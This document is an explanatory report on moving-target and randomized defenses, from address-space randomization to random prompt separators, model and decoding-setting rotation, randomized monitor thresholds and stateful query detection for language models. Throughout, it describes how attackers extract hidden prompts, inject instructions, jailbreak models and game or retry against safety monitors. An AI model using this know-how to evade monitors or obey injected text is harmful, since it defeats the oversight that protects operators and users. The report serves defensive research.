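A moving-target defense keeps changing its configuration so that what an attacker learns about it goes out of date. The idea is older than language models. Most computers use a related technique called address-space layout randomization, which puts a program's code and data at unpredictable memory addresses each time the program starts.

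### Guessing a memory address

Suppose a web server has a bug that lets an overlong request overwrite part of its memory. An attacker can use the bug to make the server jump to any address, including the address of a standard function that runs commands. Without randomization, this function has the same address on every machine with the same software, so one attack works on all of them. Randomizing the address forces the attacker to guess it, and a wrong guess usually crashes the process.

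Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked the Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux system. The position of the standard library had only 16 bits of randomness, or 65,536 possible values, and their program tried them in order. Each try made the server jump to the address where a harmless function that pauses the program would be if the guess was right. After a wrong guess, the process crashed and the server started a new one with the same layout. After a right guess, the connection hung for 16 seconds, which revealed the position of the whole library, including the function that runs commands. The attack took an average of 216 seconds.

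Shacham and colleagues proved that changing the layout after every guess at most doubles the attacker's work, which is equivalent to making the secret one bit longer. If the layout is fixed and the secret has *n* bits, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess and needs (2ⁿ + 1)/2 guesses on average. If the layout changes every time, a wrong guess doesn't rule out any value for the next one, so each guess succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ and the attacker needs 2ⁿ guesses on average.

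The size of a secret matters far more against guessing than how often it changes. In the Apache attack, changing the layout after each guess would have raised the average time from 216 seconds to about seven minutes. A 64-bit system has at least 40 bits available for randomization, and finding a fixed 40-bit secret at the same speed would take about 115 years.

Changing the secret helps the defender slightly here, because an attacker who tries a different address each time can rule out wrong ones while the secret stays fixed. In the retry attack, a fresh draw helps the attacker, who resends the same text and would learn nothing new from a fixed monitor.

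Frequent changes are more useful when the secret configuration leaks. Shacham and colleagues note that some bugs reveal a memory address directly, and a new memory layout makes that address useless to an attacker.

Crashes are probably not a reliable way to catch an attacker. An administrator is unlikely to react within 216 seconds, and a program that shuts the server down after a crash lets anyone easily take the site offline. If the program reacts only to ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute and still succeed in about two and a half days on average. Blocking the sender fails against an attacker who controls thousands of machines.

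### Which attacks a changing secret disrupts

Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (2011), asked more generally when it helps to keep changing a secret. Changing the secret has no effect on attacks that don't depend on it, such as a malicious database command that works wherever the program sits in memory. It also has no effect if the attacker can trick the program into applying the secret to the attacker's own data. If one probe reveals the whole secret, the defender has to change it before the attacker can use it, and may have only the time of two network round trips to do so.

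The benefit is greatest against attackers who learn a secret piece by piece. In their example, the secret is a four-byte key, and the attacker can find each byte separately. A byte has 256 possible values, so the attack needs at most 1,024 probes, even though there are more than four billion keys. If the defender changes the key partway through, the attacker has to start again from the first byte. Their model implies these averages:

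| How often the key changes | Probes needed on average |
|---|---|
| Never | 514 |
| Every 100 probes | 110,000 |
| Every 25 probes | 8.5 million |
| Every 4 probes | 17 billion |

Evans and colleagues consider it ineffective to change the configuration even as often as every 50 probes. At the speed of the Apache attack, 110,000 probes would take about 12 minutes.

People who attack a text monitor also make progress in small steps, so frequent changes could in principle send them back to the start, but only if the changes affect what they have learned. If the operator of the example monitor draws a new threshold every hour, an attacker who has reworded a text until its score fell from 0.58 to 0.49 keeps that progress, because the scores stay the same. To make the attacker start again, the operator would have to switch to a monitor with different weaknesses.

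Evans and colleagues also describe a design that needs no secret. The operator runs two copies of a program with different memory layouts, sends both the same input and raises an alarm if they behave differently. If no address is valid in both copies, an attack that relies on an address can't work on both. This resembles the strict rule for two monitors, which blocks a text if either monitor flags it. The design would be hard to apply to chatbots, because two copies that sample their answers will differ on harmless questions too.

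### Random separators around untrusted text

Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, which wraps untrusted text in randomly chosen separators, hides the structure of a prompt instead of the layout of memory. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* gives a formula for an attacker who knows all *n* separators but not which one is in use. The attacker includes a guess in each attack, and the chance of a breach is

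1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) · *P*.

The formula counts every right guess as a breach. *P* is the average chance of a breach after a wrong guess, which is above zero because a model sometimes obeys instructions even when they are between the separators. With 84 separators and a *P* of 5%, the chance of a breach is 6.1% per attempt. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is about 96%.

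Correct guesses of the separator account for only 1.2 of the 6.1 percentage points of risk. Even with an unlimited supply of separators, the attacker would still succeed 5% of the time on a single attempt and 92% of the time at least once in 50. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because some texts work often and others hardly ever, but an attacker can concentrate on the ones that work. The most useful improvement is therefore to lower *P* by finding separators that block more attacks when the attacker guesses wrong.

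To find such separators, the paper's team wrote 100 by hand, tested them against 20 strong attacks and kept the 20 that failed less than 20% of the time. A language model then produced variations, which yielded 84 separators that each failed at most 10% of the time. The best were long strings of ordinary symbols with explicit labels such as "BEGIN". Separators made of emojis all failed at least 10% of the time.

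The wording of the system prompt mattered even more. On GPT-3.5, attacks succeeded between 21% and 95% of the time, depending on which of five prompts explained the separators. The most effective prompt said that the user's input was between the separators and that the model should ignore instructions there. Choosing among the five at random would have let through about 47% of attacks, more than twice as many as always using the best one.

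The main test used the best prompt and the best separators against 1,200 attack texts of 12 kinds, with five attempts each. The success rates were:

| Model | All attacks | Most successful kind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 4.8% (fake completion) |
| GPT-4 | 1.9% | 5.8% (fake completion) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.3% | 10.0% (role playing) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.2% | 33.4% (role playing) |

In a fake completion, the attacker writes text that makes the model's task look finished and then adds a new task. In role playing, the attacker persuades the model to adopt a character with no restrictions. Neither approach requires knowing the separator.

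These rates are low, but they don't show that the randomness helped. The attacks came from a fixed collection, and the paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work. Against attacks that don't try to guess the separator, choosing one at random works only as well as the average separator in the pool, so always using the best one would work better. Randomness helps only when attackers know or can discover the separators.

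### A new separator for every request

Attackers may well discover them, because models often reveal what is in their prompts. Promptfoo, a company that makes security-testing tools, summarizes a study in which adversarial questions made 1,064 of 1,200 deployed applications reveal parts of their hidden prompts. Deep and colleagues extracted all three of their planted secrets from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when each relied only on its default safety settings. For Gemini and GPT-5.4, this took at most ten rounds.

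The 2026 version by Dorzhiev and Liu generates a new pair of separators for each request, so a leaked separator is useless for later requests. The program hashes the time, a session number and a fresh random number, then puts 24 characters of the result into markers labeled "BEGIN" and "END", which makes the markers infeasible to guess.

The new version did better in the tests, but probably not for this reason. On Llama-3.3-70B, the success rate of the attack with disguised words fell from 88% to 38%, as mentioned earlier, over 100 runs of each version. The success rate of another attack, which splits its instructions into pieces, fell from 87% to 13% over 30 runs of each. No separator leaked in these runs, and the attack texts were fixed templates that could not have used a leaked separator anyway.

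The gain may therefore come from the form of the new separators. They are all more than 30 characters long and explicitly labeled, like the best ones in the original search, while the old pool was more mixed. One could easily check this by generating one hashed pair and using it for all 100 runs. If the success rate stayed near 38%, the form of the separators would explain the improvement. Dorzhiev and Liu did not report such a test.

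The improvement was also specific to the model. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same disguised attack succeeded 45% of the time with the old pool and 38% with the new separators, a difference that could be due to chance.

When an attack text explicitly asked the model to repeat its separators, the model did so every time in both versions. Using a new pair of separators for each request limits the damage but doesn't prevent the leak. Dorzhiev and Liu suggest adding a filter that checks the response for separators before the user sees it. A program can do this reliably because it has the exact strings to search for.

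The new version stopped leaks in only one attack, which had exposed the old version's separators 47% of the time. The attacker's instructions in that attack failed against both versions, so the tests never measured whether the design works as intended, when an attacker obtains a separator and uses it in a second attack. Such a test would probably show a benefit, because frequent changes also protect memory addresses against this kind of reuse.

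### Rotating between models

An operator can also vary which model answers a query. In *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) sent each query to eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and several versions of Llama 2. Their program scored every answer for quality and toxicity, discarded refusals and low-scoring answers, and picked one of the rest at random.

The test used only four attack prompts. The most successful, a word game in which harmless words stood for harmful ones, got a harmful answer from three of the eight chatbots. The combined system never gave a harmful answer and never refused.

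The random choice did not contribute to this result. The filter had already removed the harmful answers, so always returning the answer with the highest score would have been just as safe. The design could also make some attacks easier. If seven chatbots refuse a dangerous request and one answers it, the program discards the seven refusals, and only the toxicity score can stop the remaining answer. The score came from Perspective, a service for rating toxic language, which might not flag politely worded instructions for making a weapon.

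Rotating between models without a filter would be vulnerable to retries. If the operator picked one of the eight chatbots at random for each query, the word game would work 37.5% of the time on the first try and 99% of the time within ten tries. Always using one of the five chatbots that resisted the game would block it every time, but nobody can know in advance which chatbot will resist the next attack.

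### Rotating prompts and decoding settings

*FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) used a single model and varied how it picks each token. It changed the temperature and two settings that limit the choice to the most likely tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of them, and top-p keeps just enough for their probabilities to reach a chosen total.

These settings can affect whether a jailbreak works because the rest of a response often depends on how it begins. In one example, the same attack produced a response that continued with "Here's" under one group of settings and with "However, I'm unable" under another. The defense tests combinations of settings on a set of harmful requests beforehand, then picks a combination at random for each query, with unequal probabilities. It also picks from a pool of reworded system prompts that did well in testing.

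They compared the full defense with two simpler versions, one that kept the same settings throughout and one that picked settings at random without testing them first. Averaged over four kinds of attack, the success rates were:

| Model | Fixed settings | Random settings | Full defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 50.5% | 49.0% | 14.5% |
| Vicuna | 11.5% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| Guanaco | 5.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
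| Llama 2 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Falcon | 10.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

Random settings were about as bad as fixed ones on every model except Falcon. Most of the improvement must therefore come from selecting good settings and prompts. Always using the best combination might have worked just as well, but Chen and colleagues did not report that comparison.

The paper's data and its description of the method also have problems. The same four success rates for Dolphin appear in two tables, next to different attacks. The published algorithm makes a setting less likely to be used if it led to refusals in testing, although the defense is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. It is unclear whether the experiments used the algorithm as published.

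Chen and colleagues ran two tests with what they describe as adaptive or better-informed attackers. In one, the attacker chose the decoding settings that made each attack most effective. This raised the success rate of GCG, the attack that adds nonsense characters, from 6% to 38% on Dolphin without the defense, but left it at 10% with the defense. An operator could get the same protection by not letting users change the settings. In the other test, the attacker told the model not to say "I'm sorry", the phrase that the defense uses to recognize refusals. Both attacks in this test failed every time on Llama 2, but they had also failed every time without a defense, so the test doesn't show whether the defense helped.

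### Attackers who never see the configuration

An attacker often doesn't need to know how a defensive prompt is worded. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes an automated attacker that kept rewriting its prompts without knowing the defense's wording. Within 50 queries, it found a version that got past GPT-4.1-mini's strongest single prompt defense every time. It failed on all 900 queries against Claude Sonnet 5, although a different model wrote those attacks.

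Hiding the prompt would not have stopped the successful attacker, who never saw it. Rotating the prompt might have slowed the search, since a rewording that worked against one version could fail against the next, but the paper did not test this. The difference between the two models suggests that an operator may gain more by choosing a resistant model than by varying the prompt of a vulnerable one. An operator can also separate instructions from data outside the model. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), adaptive attacks slightly weakened a text-based defense, but none of 12 attempts to authorize an action got past a boundary backed by a mathematical proof.

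Varying the model can still stop attacks that someone prepared on another copy. *Locking it down*, from the security company Sophos, describes a method called LLM salting, which slightly alters the pattern of internal activity that leads a model to refuse. In the company's tests on Llama 2 and Vicuna, GCG attacks prepared on the original model no longer worked on the altered one, and ordinary answers did not get worse. If each operator altered its own copy differently, an attack prepared on one copy might fail on the others. Address randomization has the same purpose of keeping one attack from working on every machine. The Sophos tests don't show that the altered model would resist an attacker who can query it directly.

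A defense can also change in response to attacks instead of at random. *EvoDefense* (2026) describes a system that refines its defense strategies using feedback from earlier exchanges, and reports that it blocked more attacks than existing black-box defenses. Random rotation leaves each configuration's weaknesses in place. A system that learns from attacks could remove some of them, but only if it detects the attacks first.

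### Testing and auditing a moving target

A small pool of configurations is fairly easy to test, while a larger one is harder both to guess and to test. With 84 separators, a tester can run a known attack once against each and learn the exact share of separators it gets past, provided the model runs at temperature 0 on a server with repeatable output. This takes fewer runs than the 299 needed to show a miss rate below 1% by random sampling. Combining the separators with five system prompts would raise the number to 420. Chen, Guo and Yan's defense has 3,990 combinations of settings, before counting extra variations and system prompts. If a defense generates new separators for each request, the tester can't try them all and has to sample.

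To replay a decision, an investigator needs to know which configuration the program picked. This is easy for separators. In Dorzhiev and Liu's version, anyone with the logged time, session number and random number can recompute the pair of separators. They consider this a weakness because an insider who reads the logs could do the same, so they recommend a keyed hash for real use. An auditor with the key could still recompute the separators.

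Rotating between models makes replay much harder. The operator of an eight-chatbot system would have to keep the exact version of each chatbot, which is impossible if other companies run them and update or retire them. Logging every candidate answer and its score would at least show why the program chose a particular answer. Chen, Guo and Yan acknowledge that changing the settings may also make a model less predictable for ordinary users.

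Unannounced changes can also make a defense look stronger than it is. The attack that beat GPT-4.1-mini within 50 queries no longer worked in later tests, and the paper does not establish whether this was because the provider had changed the model. The same model still made harmful tool calls in 41% of trials with a more varied set of prompts. An operator who reran only the old attack might have concluded that the weakness was gone.

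## Do random monitors resist adaptive attackers better?

A random monitor resists adaptive attackers better than a fixed one if attackers lose enough when they are flagged, and worse if they lose nothing. Most of the theory comes from research on spam filters and network security, where an attacker wants to do as much damage as possible without setting off an alarm.

### A game of thresholds

Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, give the example of an attacker who tries to break into a server by guessing passwords. Faster guessing is more likely to succeed but also looks more suspicious. If the monitor flags anyone who exceeds a fixed number of login attempts per second, an attacker who knows that number can guess at exactly that speed without being flagged.

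In their game, the defender chooses a threshold *t* and the attacker chooses the strength of the attack, *a*. The attacker's payoff is

*r*(*a*) if *a* ≤ *t*, and −*p* if *a* > *t*.

Here *r*(*a*) is the reward, which rises with attack strength, and *p* is the penalty for a flag, such as a blocked internet address. The attacker can also choose not to attack, for a payoff of zero. The defender's losses come from false alarms, missed attacks by people who don't adapt to the monitor, and damage from an adaptive attack that gets through.

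Now suppose the defender draws the threshold at random, so that the monitor flags an attack of a given strength with probability *D*. On average, the attack is worth

(1 − *D*) · *r* − *D* · *p*,

which is negative if *D* is greater than *r*/(*r* + *p*). With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 2, the monitor has to flag the attack more than 83% of the time to make it unprofitable. With a penalty of 20, 33% is just about enough. The defender can therefore deter strong attacks by using a strict threshold some of the time, without paying for its false alarms all of the time.

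This result differs from the earlier finding that a random threshold is no better than the best fixed one because they assume different things about the attacker. The earlier finding assumes the attacker cares only about getting past the monitor, so the lowest-scoring version of an attack is always the best. Lisý and colleagues assume that an attacker who lowers the score also does less damage.

### What the defender saves

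Lisý and colleagues solve the game in two ways. In a Nash equilibrium, the two sides choose at the same time, as in matching pennies. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender first commits to a set of probabilities and reveals them, and the attacker then picks the best reply without seeing the draw.

The defender did better by announcing the probabilities, because an attacker who knew them chose the weakest attack in the defender's range. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker also randomized, so strong attacks sometimes succeeded.

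In calculations using performance data for 34 detectors from a real intrusion detection system, a random threshold cut the defender's expected cost by an average of 15% in the Stackelberg equilibrium and 9% in the Nash equilibrium. The comparison was with the best fixed threshold, chosen with an adaptive attacker in mind. Randomizing also reduced the strength of the attacks by more than half. Choosing randomly between just two thresholds was enough to reduce the cost substantially.

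No real attackers took part, so these savings depend on the assumed costs. They also depend on the defender tolerating more false alarms than most chatbot operators would. In the password example, the defender used a lenient threshold 54% of the time, but 13.5% of the time used one that flagged almost 80% of normal activity.

### Attackers who profit even when caught

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, assume instead that the attacker keeps the reward even after a flag. The publisher of a fake news story, for example, has already earned the advertising money by the time the platform reacts. In the model, a flagged attacker loses a fixed amount *c*, which represents lost future business.

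They prove that the defender should normally randomize, and that random thresholds on the attacker's reward are all the defender needs. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the possible rewards in increasing order, the defender should use most thresholds in the chosen range with probability

(*r*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ₋₁) / *c*.

This makes the extra risk of a stronger attack cancel its extra reward. Suppose a message is worth $1 more to the attacker for every 0.01 of its score, and a flag costs the attacker $20. Each step of 0.01 then gets 5% of the draws, so the draws cover 20 steps, or a range 0.2 wide. This is the same width as the example monitor's range from 0.4 to 0.6. If a flag cost $5, each step would need 20% of the draws, and the range would be 0.05 wide.

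Dritsoula and colleagues note that their assumption does not suit a spam filter, because a blocked email earns the spammer nothing. For language models, the assumption fits a monitor that reviews conversations after users have read the answers, while the game of Lisý and colleagues fits a monitor that blocks answers before users see them.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, drop this assumption and also let the defender be unsure what the attacker wants. The defender still has to randomize. They point out that a random threshold can produce any pattern of flagging probabilities. The program computes the desired probability for an input, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and flags the input if the number is no higher than that probability.

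An operator can therefore leave the classifier unchanged and randomize only the decision. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2015) similarly separates learning what attackers want from deciding how to respond.

In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) randomize the whole classifier, not just the threshold. In their game, the defender draws a classifier at random, and the attacker randomly draws the changes to each attack. They tested the resulting classifier on spam and on malware hidden in PDF files, allowing every method the same 1% false alarm rate. It resisted increasingly strong attacks better than a standard classifier did.

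InvarSVM, an older method that does not randomize, did so too. On spam, both methods spread their weight more evenly over many words, which forces a spammer to change more of them. A fixed classifier can do this too, and Rota Bulò and colleagues leave open how much of their method's gain comes from the randomness.

### The example monitor under three rules

In the earlier example, an attacker wants a hijacked email agent to send out ten confidential files, one per message. The monitor gives higher scores to messages that reveal more. With a threshold fixed at 0.5, the attacker writes ten messages that score 0.49, and all of them pass.

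If the monitor draws a new threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 for each message, the result depends on what happens after a flag:

| Score of each message | Free retries: messages needed on average | Access ends at the first flag: chance that all ten pass | Access ends at the third flag: chance that all ten pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.41 | 10.5 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.45 | 13.3 | 5.6% | 39% |
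| 0.49 | 18.2 | 0.25% | 4.2% |
| 0.59 | 200 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

If an attacker can retry without penalty, a message that scores 0.49 passes after about 1.8 tries on average. A message that scores 0.59, which the fixed monitor would always block, still passes after about 20 tries.

If the first flag ends the attacker's access, the chance of getting all ten files out with messages that score 0.49 is 0.55¹⁰, or 0.25%. The attacker's best option is to lower the score to 0.4, where every message passes. The random monitor then limits the attacker as much as a fixed threshold of 0.4 would, but with far fewer false alarms.

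The operator can forgive two flags and end access at the third without losing much deterrence. If the value of a message is proportional to its score, the attacker then gets the most on average by aiming for a score of about 0.41.

All of this assumes that a lower score means a weaker attack. A monitor's score measures how harmful a text looks, and a skilled attacker may be able to lower the score without making the text less harmful. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports a test in which a detector with one fixed threshold flagged none of the adaptive attacks, although nearly all of them succeeded. If such attacks can reach 0.39 as easily as 0.49, a random threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 will not stop them.

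### Harmless texts near the threshold

The random monitor also flags some harmless texts that the fixed one would always allow. Suppose that out of a million harmless texts, 2,000 score between 0.4 and 0.5, 1,000 between 0.5 and 0.6, and 1,000 above 0.6. The fixed monitor flags the last two groups, or 2,000 texts. The random monitor flags on average a quarter of the first group, three quarters of the second and all of the third, for an average total of 2,250 texts.

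The number of false alarms goes up because harmless texts usually become rarer as the score rises, so more of them score just below 0.5 than just above it. A fair comparison has to correct for this. If the 1,000 texts above 0.6 are split evenly between those below 0.7 and those above it, the operator can return to 2,000 false alarms by drawing the threshold at random between about 0.417 and 0.617. The cautious attacker then lowers its score to 0.417 instead of 0.4, so the random monitor keeps most of its advantage.

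But the new false alarms fall repeatedly on the same people. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), which studied defenses that guard a password, reports significantly more false alarms on harmless prompts written to be difficult than on ordinary ones. If a nurse sends ten questions about drug doses and each scores 0.45, the fixed monitor allows them all. The random monitor has a 94% chance of flagging at least one and a 47% chance of flagging at least three.

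Ending access at the first flag would therefore lock out almost every such nurse, and ending it at the third would lock out about half. The operator of an email agent can pause it and have someone look at the message, so a false alarm causes a delay of a few minutes. For a chatbot with millions of users, ending access after one or a few random flags would be hard to justify without a quick way to appeal.

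### How much a flag has to cost

Between free retries and a permanent ban, a flag has some price. Suppose again that each 0.01 of score is worth $1, so a message that scores 0.5 is worth $50. The attacker resends each message until it passes, and every flag costs *C* dollars. On average, a message that scores *s* within the monitor's range earns

100*s* − *C* · (0.2 / (0.6 − *s*) − 1).

The expression in parentheses is the average number of flags before the message passes. For a flag that costs up to $20, the attacker's best score is 0.6 − √(0.002*C*), which gives these results:

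| Cost of a flag | Attacker's best score | Flags per message that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Just under 0.6 | No limit |
| $1 | 0.56 | 3.5 |
| $5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| $10 | 0.46 | 0.4 |
| $20 or more | 0.40 | 0 |

The fixed monitor keeps attacks just below a score of 0.5, whatever a flag costs. The random monitor allows stronger attacks if a flag costs less than $5 and limits the attacker to weaker ones if it costs more. This break-even cost rises with the value of each point of score to the attacker. If each 0.01 of score were worth $10, the break-even cost would be $50.

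For an attacker who can open new accounts, each flag costs roughly the price of an account divided by the number of flags it takes to get the account closed. If an account costs $15 and the operator closes it at the third flag, each flag costs $5, and the random monitor is no better than the fixed one. The operator can raise the cost by asking for a phone number or a credit card. The operator can also close the attacker's accounts without waiting for the monitor to flag anything.

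### Watching the series of queries

Stateful detection looks for signs of an attack across a series of queries rather than in each query alone. Chen, Carlini and Wagner developed it for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). An attacker trying to get past a classifier usually sends many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do.

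Their program stores each account's recent images as lists of numbers, produced by a network trained to give similar images similar lists. It compares each new image with the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the average difference is below a set limit, the program reports an attack and the operator closes the account. They chose the limit so that the program would flag 0.1% of the images in the training set.

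The defense was measured by the number of accounts an attacker would lose before succeeding. An attacker who followed the decision boundary needed about 14,700 queries and lost 288 accounts. One who estimated gradients lost 6,377. Other attackers disguised each query to look different from the rest, but even with the most effective disguise they lost 97 accounts per success.

Noise should make this kind of detection more effective because it forces attackers to send more queries. Both undisguised attacks lost an account about every 51 queries. At that rate, careful averaging in the harder search described earlier would raise the number of lost accounts from about three to more than 900.

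Chen, Carlini and Wagner saw a similar effect when attackers disguised their queries more heavily, though they did not test a noisy classifier. An attacker who disguised queries by changing the image's brightness used 264 accounts with a mild change and 481 with a stronger one. The stronger change made the classifier's answers less informative, so the attacker needed more of them.

Stateful detection also addresses the main weakness of a random monitor, which is that an attacker can resend the same text until it passes. Such repetition is the easiest pattern to detect, and the operator can then close the account or repeat the earlier verdict instead of drawing a new one.

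The timing of a ban can also show the attacker which query looked too similar to earlier ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before closing the account. A fixed schedule can also limit what the attacker learns. If the operator closes an account only when its query count reaches a power of two, and no account sends more than about a million queries, each ban reveals at most as much as 4.4 yes-or-no answers. But an ordinary attack may then need only half as many accounts.

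### Rejecting queries instead of closing accounts

Closing accounts does not stop an attacker who has many of them. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that such an attacker switches to another account and keeps everything learned so far. Its defense rejects every suspicious query, so the attacker learns nothing from those queries.

Blacklight divides each image into overlapping pieces, computes a hash of each piece and keeps a small selection of the hashes as a fingerprint. A small change to the image leaves most of the fingerprint the same. Blacklight counts how many hashes a new image shares with earlier images and rejects the new image if the count is too high.

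Blacklight detected most attacks within six queries. Against attackers who persisted after detection, it reduced the success rate to 0%, while the method of Chen, Carlini and Wagner left it at 78% to 100%. Their method detected fewer than 2% of the queries in an attack, because it cleared its record after each detection. Those detections are enough to close many accounts, but the attacker still gets answers to nearly all the queries.

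Later attackers also evaded this kind of detection. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), they adjusted their changes so that no two queries were similar enough to set off the alarm. The operator can respond by treating less similar queries as suspicious, but that flags more ordinary users.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove that this trade-off is unavoidable under fairly general assumptions. In their simplest model, ordinary queries cluster around whole numbers, and the detector rounds each query and reports two that round to the same number. If each query is a single number, the detector can catch at most about 68% of the attacker's changes when their standard deviation is 0.5, and at most about 38% when it is 1.

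This limits how much noise can help. An attacker can respond to noise by repeating queries, which makes the attack easier to detect, or by making bigger changes, which makes it harder to detect. Bigger changes also make the search less precise, so noise still hinders the attacker somewhat.

Both defenses were designed for images, and text would probably cause more false alarms. People often resend a question after fixing a typo, and a company's software may send thousands of prompts that differ only in a customer's name. An operator could reduce false alarms by comparing only texts that score close to the threshold. In the running example, the operator would store only texts that score above 0.4.

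### What bans cost an organized attacker

Some attackers can get thousands of accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic accuses the companies of using the answers to improve their own models. None of them had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

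These accounts were for copying a model, not for getting past a monitor, but they suggest how many accounts a determined organization can obtain. At 97 accounts per success, 24,000 accounts would have been enough for about 250 successful attacks on Chen, Carlini and Wagner's image classifier.

An attacker would get many more answers from 24,000 accounts against the example monitor. Suppose a chatbot's operator closes an account at the first flag, and the attacker wants answers to questions that score 0.49. The attacker gets an average of 1.2 answers for each account lost, so 24,000 accounts would yield about 29,000 answers. If the questions scored 0.59 instead, the same accounts would yield about 1,300 answers, whereas a monitor with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would always block those questions.

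The email attacker's chance of success was only 0.25% because all ten files had to come from one agent. A new account does not give the attacker another hijacked agent. Ending access therefore deters attacks on agents much more than attacks on chatbots, where users can sign up again and continue where they left off.

Bans still make a long search harder, though the UK AI Security Institute's researchers avoided them by using exempt accounts. An operator who also links accounts that share a payment card or send similar texts can close many of them after a single flag.

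### No direct test on language models

A search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test comparing random and fixed monitors for language models at the same false alarm rate. Recent work mostly assumes a fixed monitor. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines the monitor as deterministic, with the temperature set to 0. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares several ways of deciding when to raise an alarm and recommends a single threshold as simple and effective.

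*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) allows for random monitors in its theory of attacks spread over several messages. But its upper bound on the chance of failure uses only the monitor's worst-case error rates, so it doesn't reflect any benefit from being unpredictable.

Matching the false alarm rates requires a large set of harmless examples. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) describes setting the thresholds of several monitors for false alarm rates of 1% or 5%, using only 51 harmless examples. Each false alarm changes the rate by about two percentage points, so no threshold could produce a rate of exactly 1%. With enough examples, a tester who can see the scores could calculate the random monitor's rate directly and shift its range until the two monitors' rates matched.

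The attackers in such a test would also need a reason to avoid flags. If they could retry without penalty, the random monitor would almost certainly lose. If their first flag ended the test, the monitor would look much better than it would against an attacker who could switch to another account. A useful test would run the same attackers with different limits on the number of flags, and report how many attacks succeeded and how harmful those attacks were.
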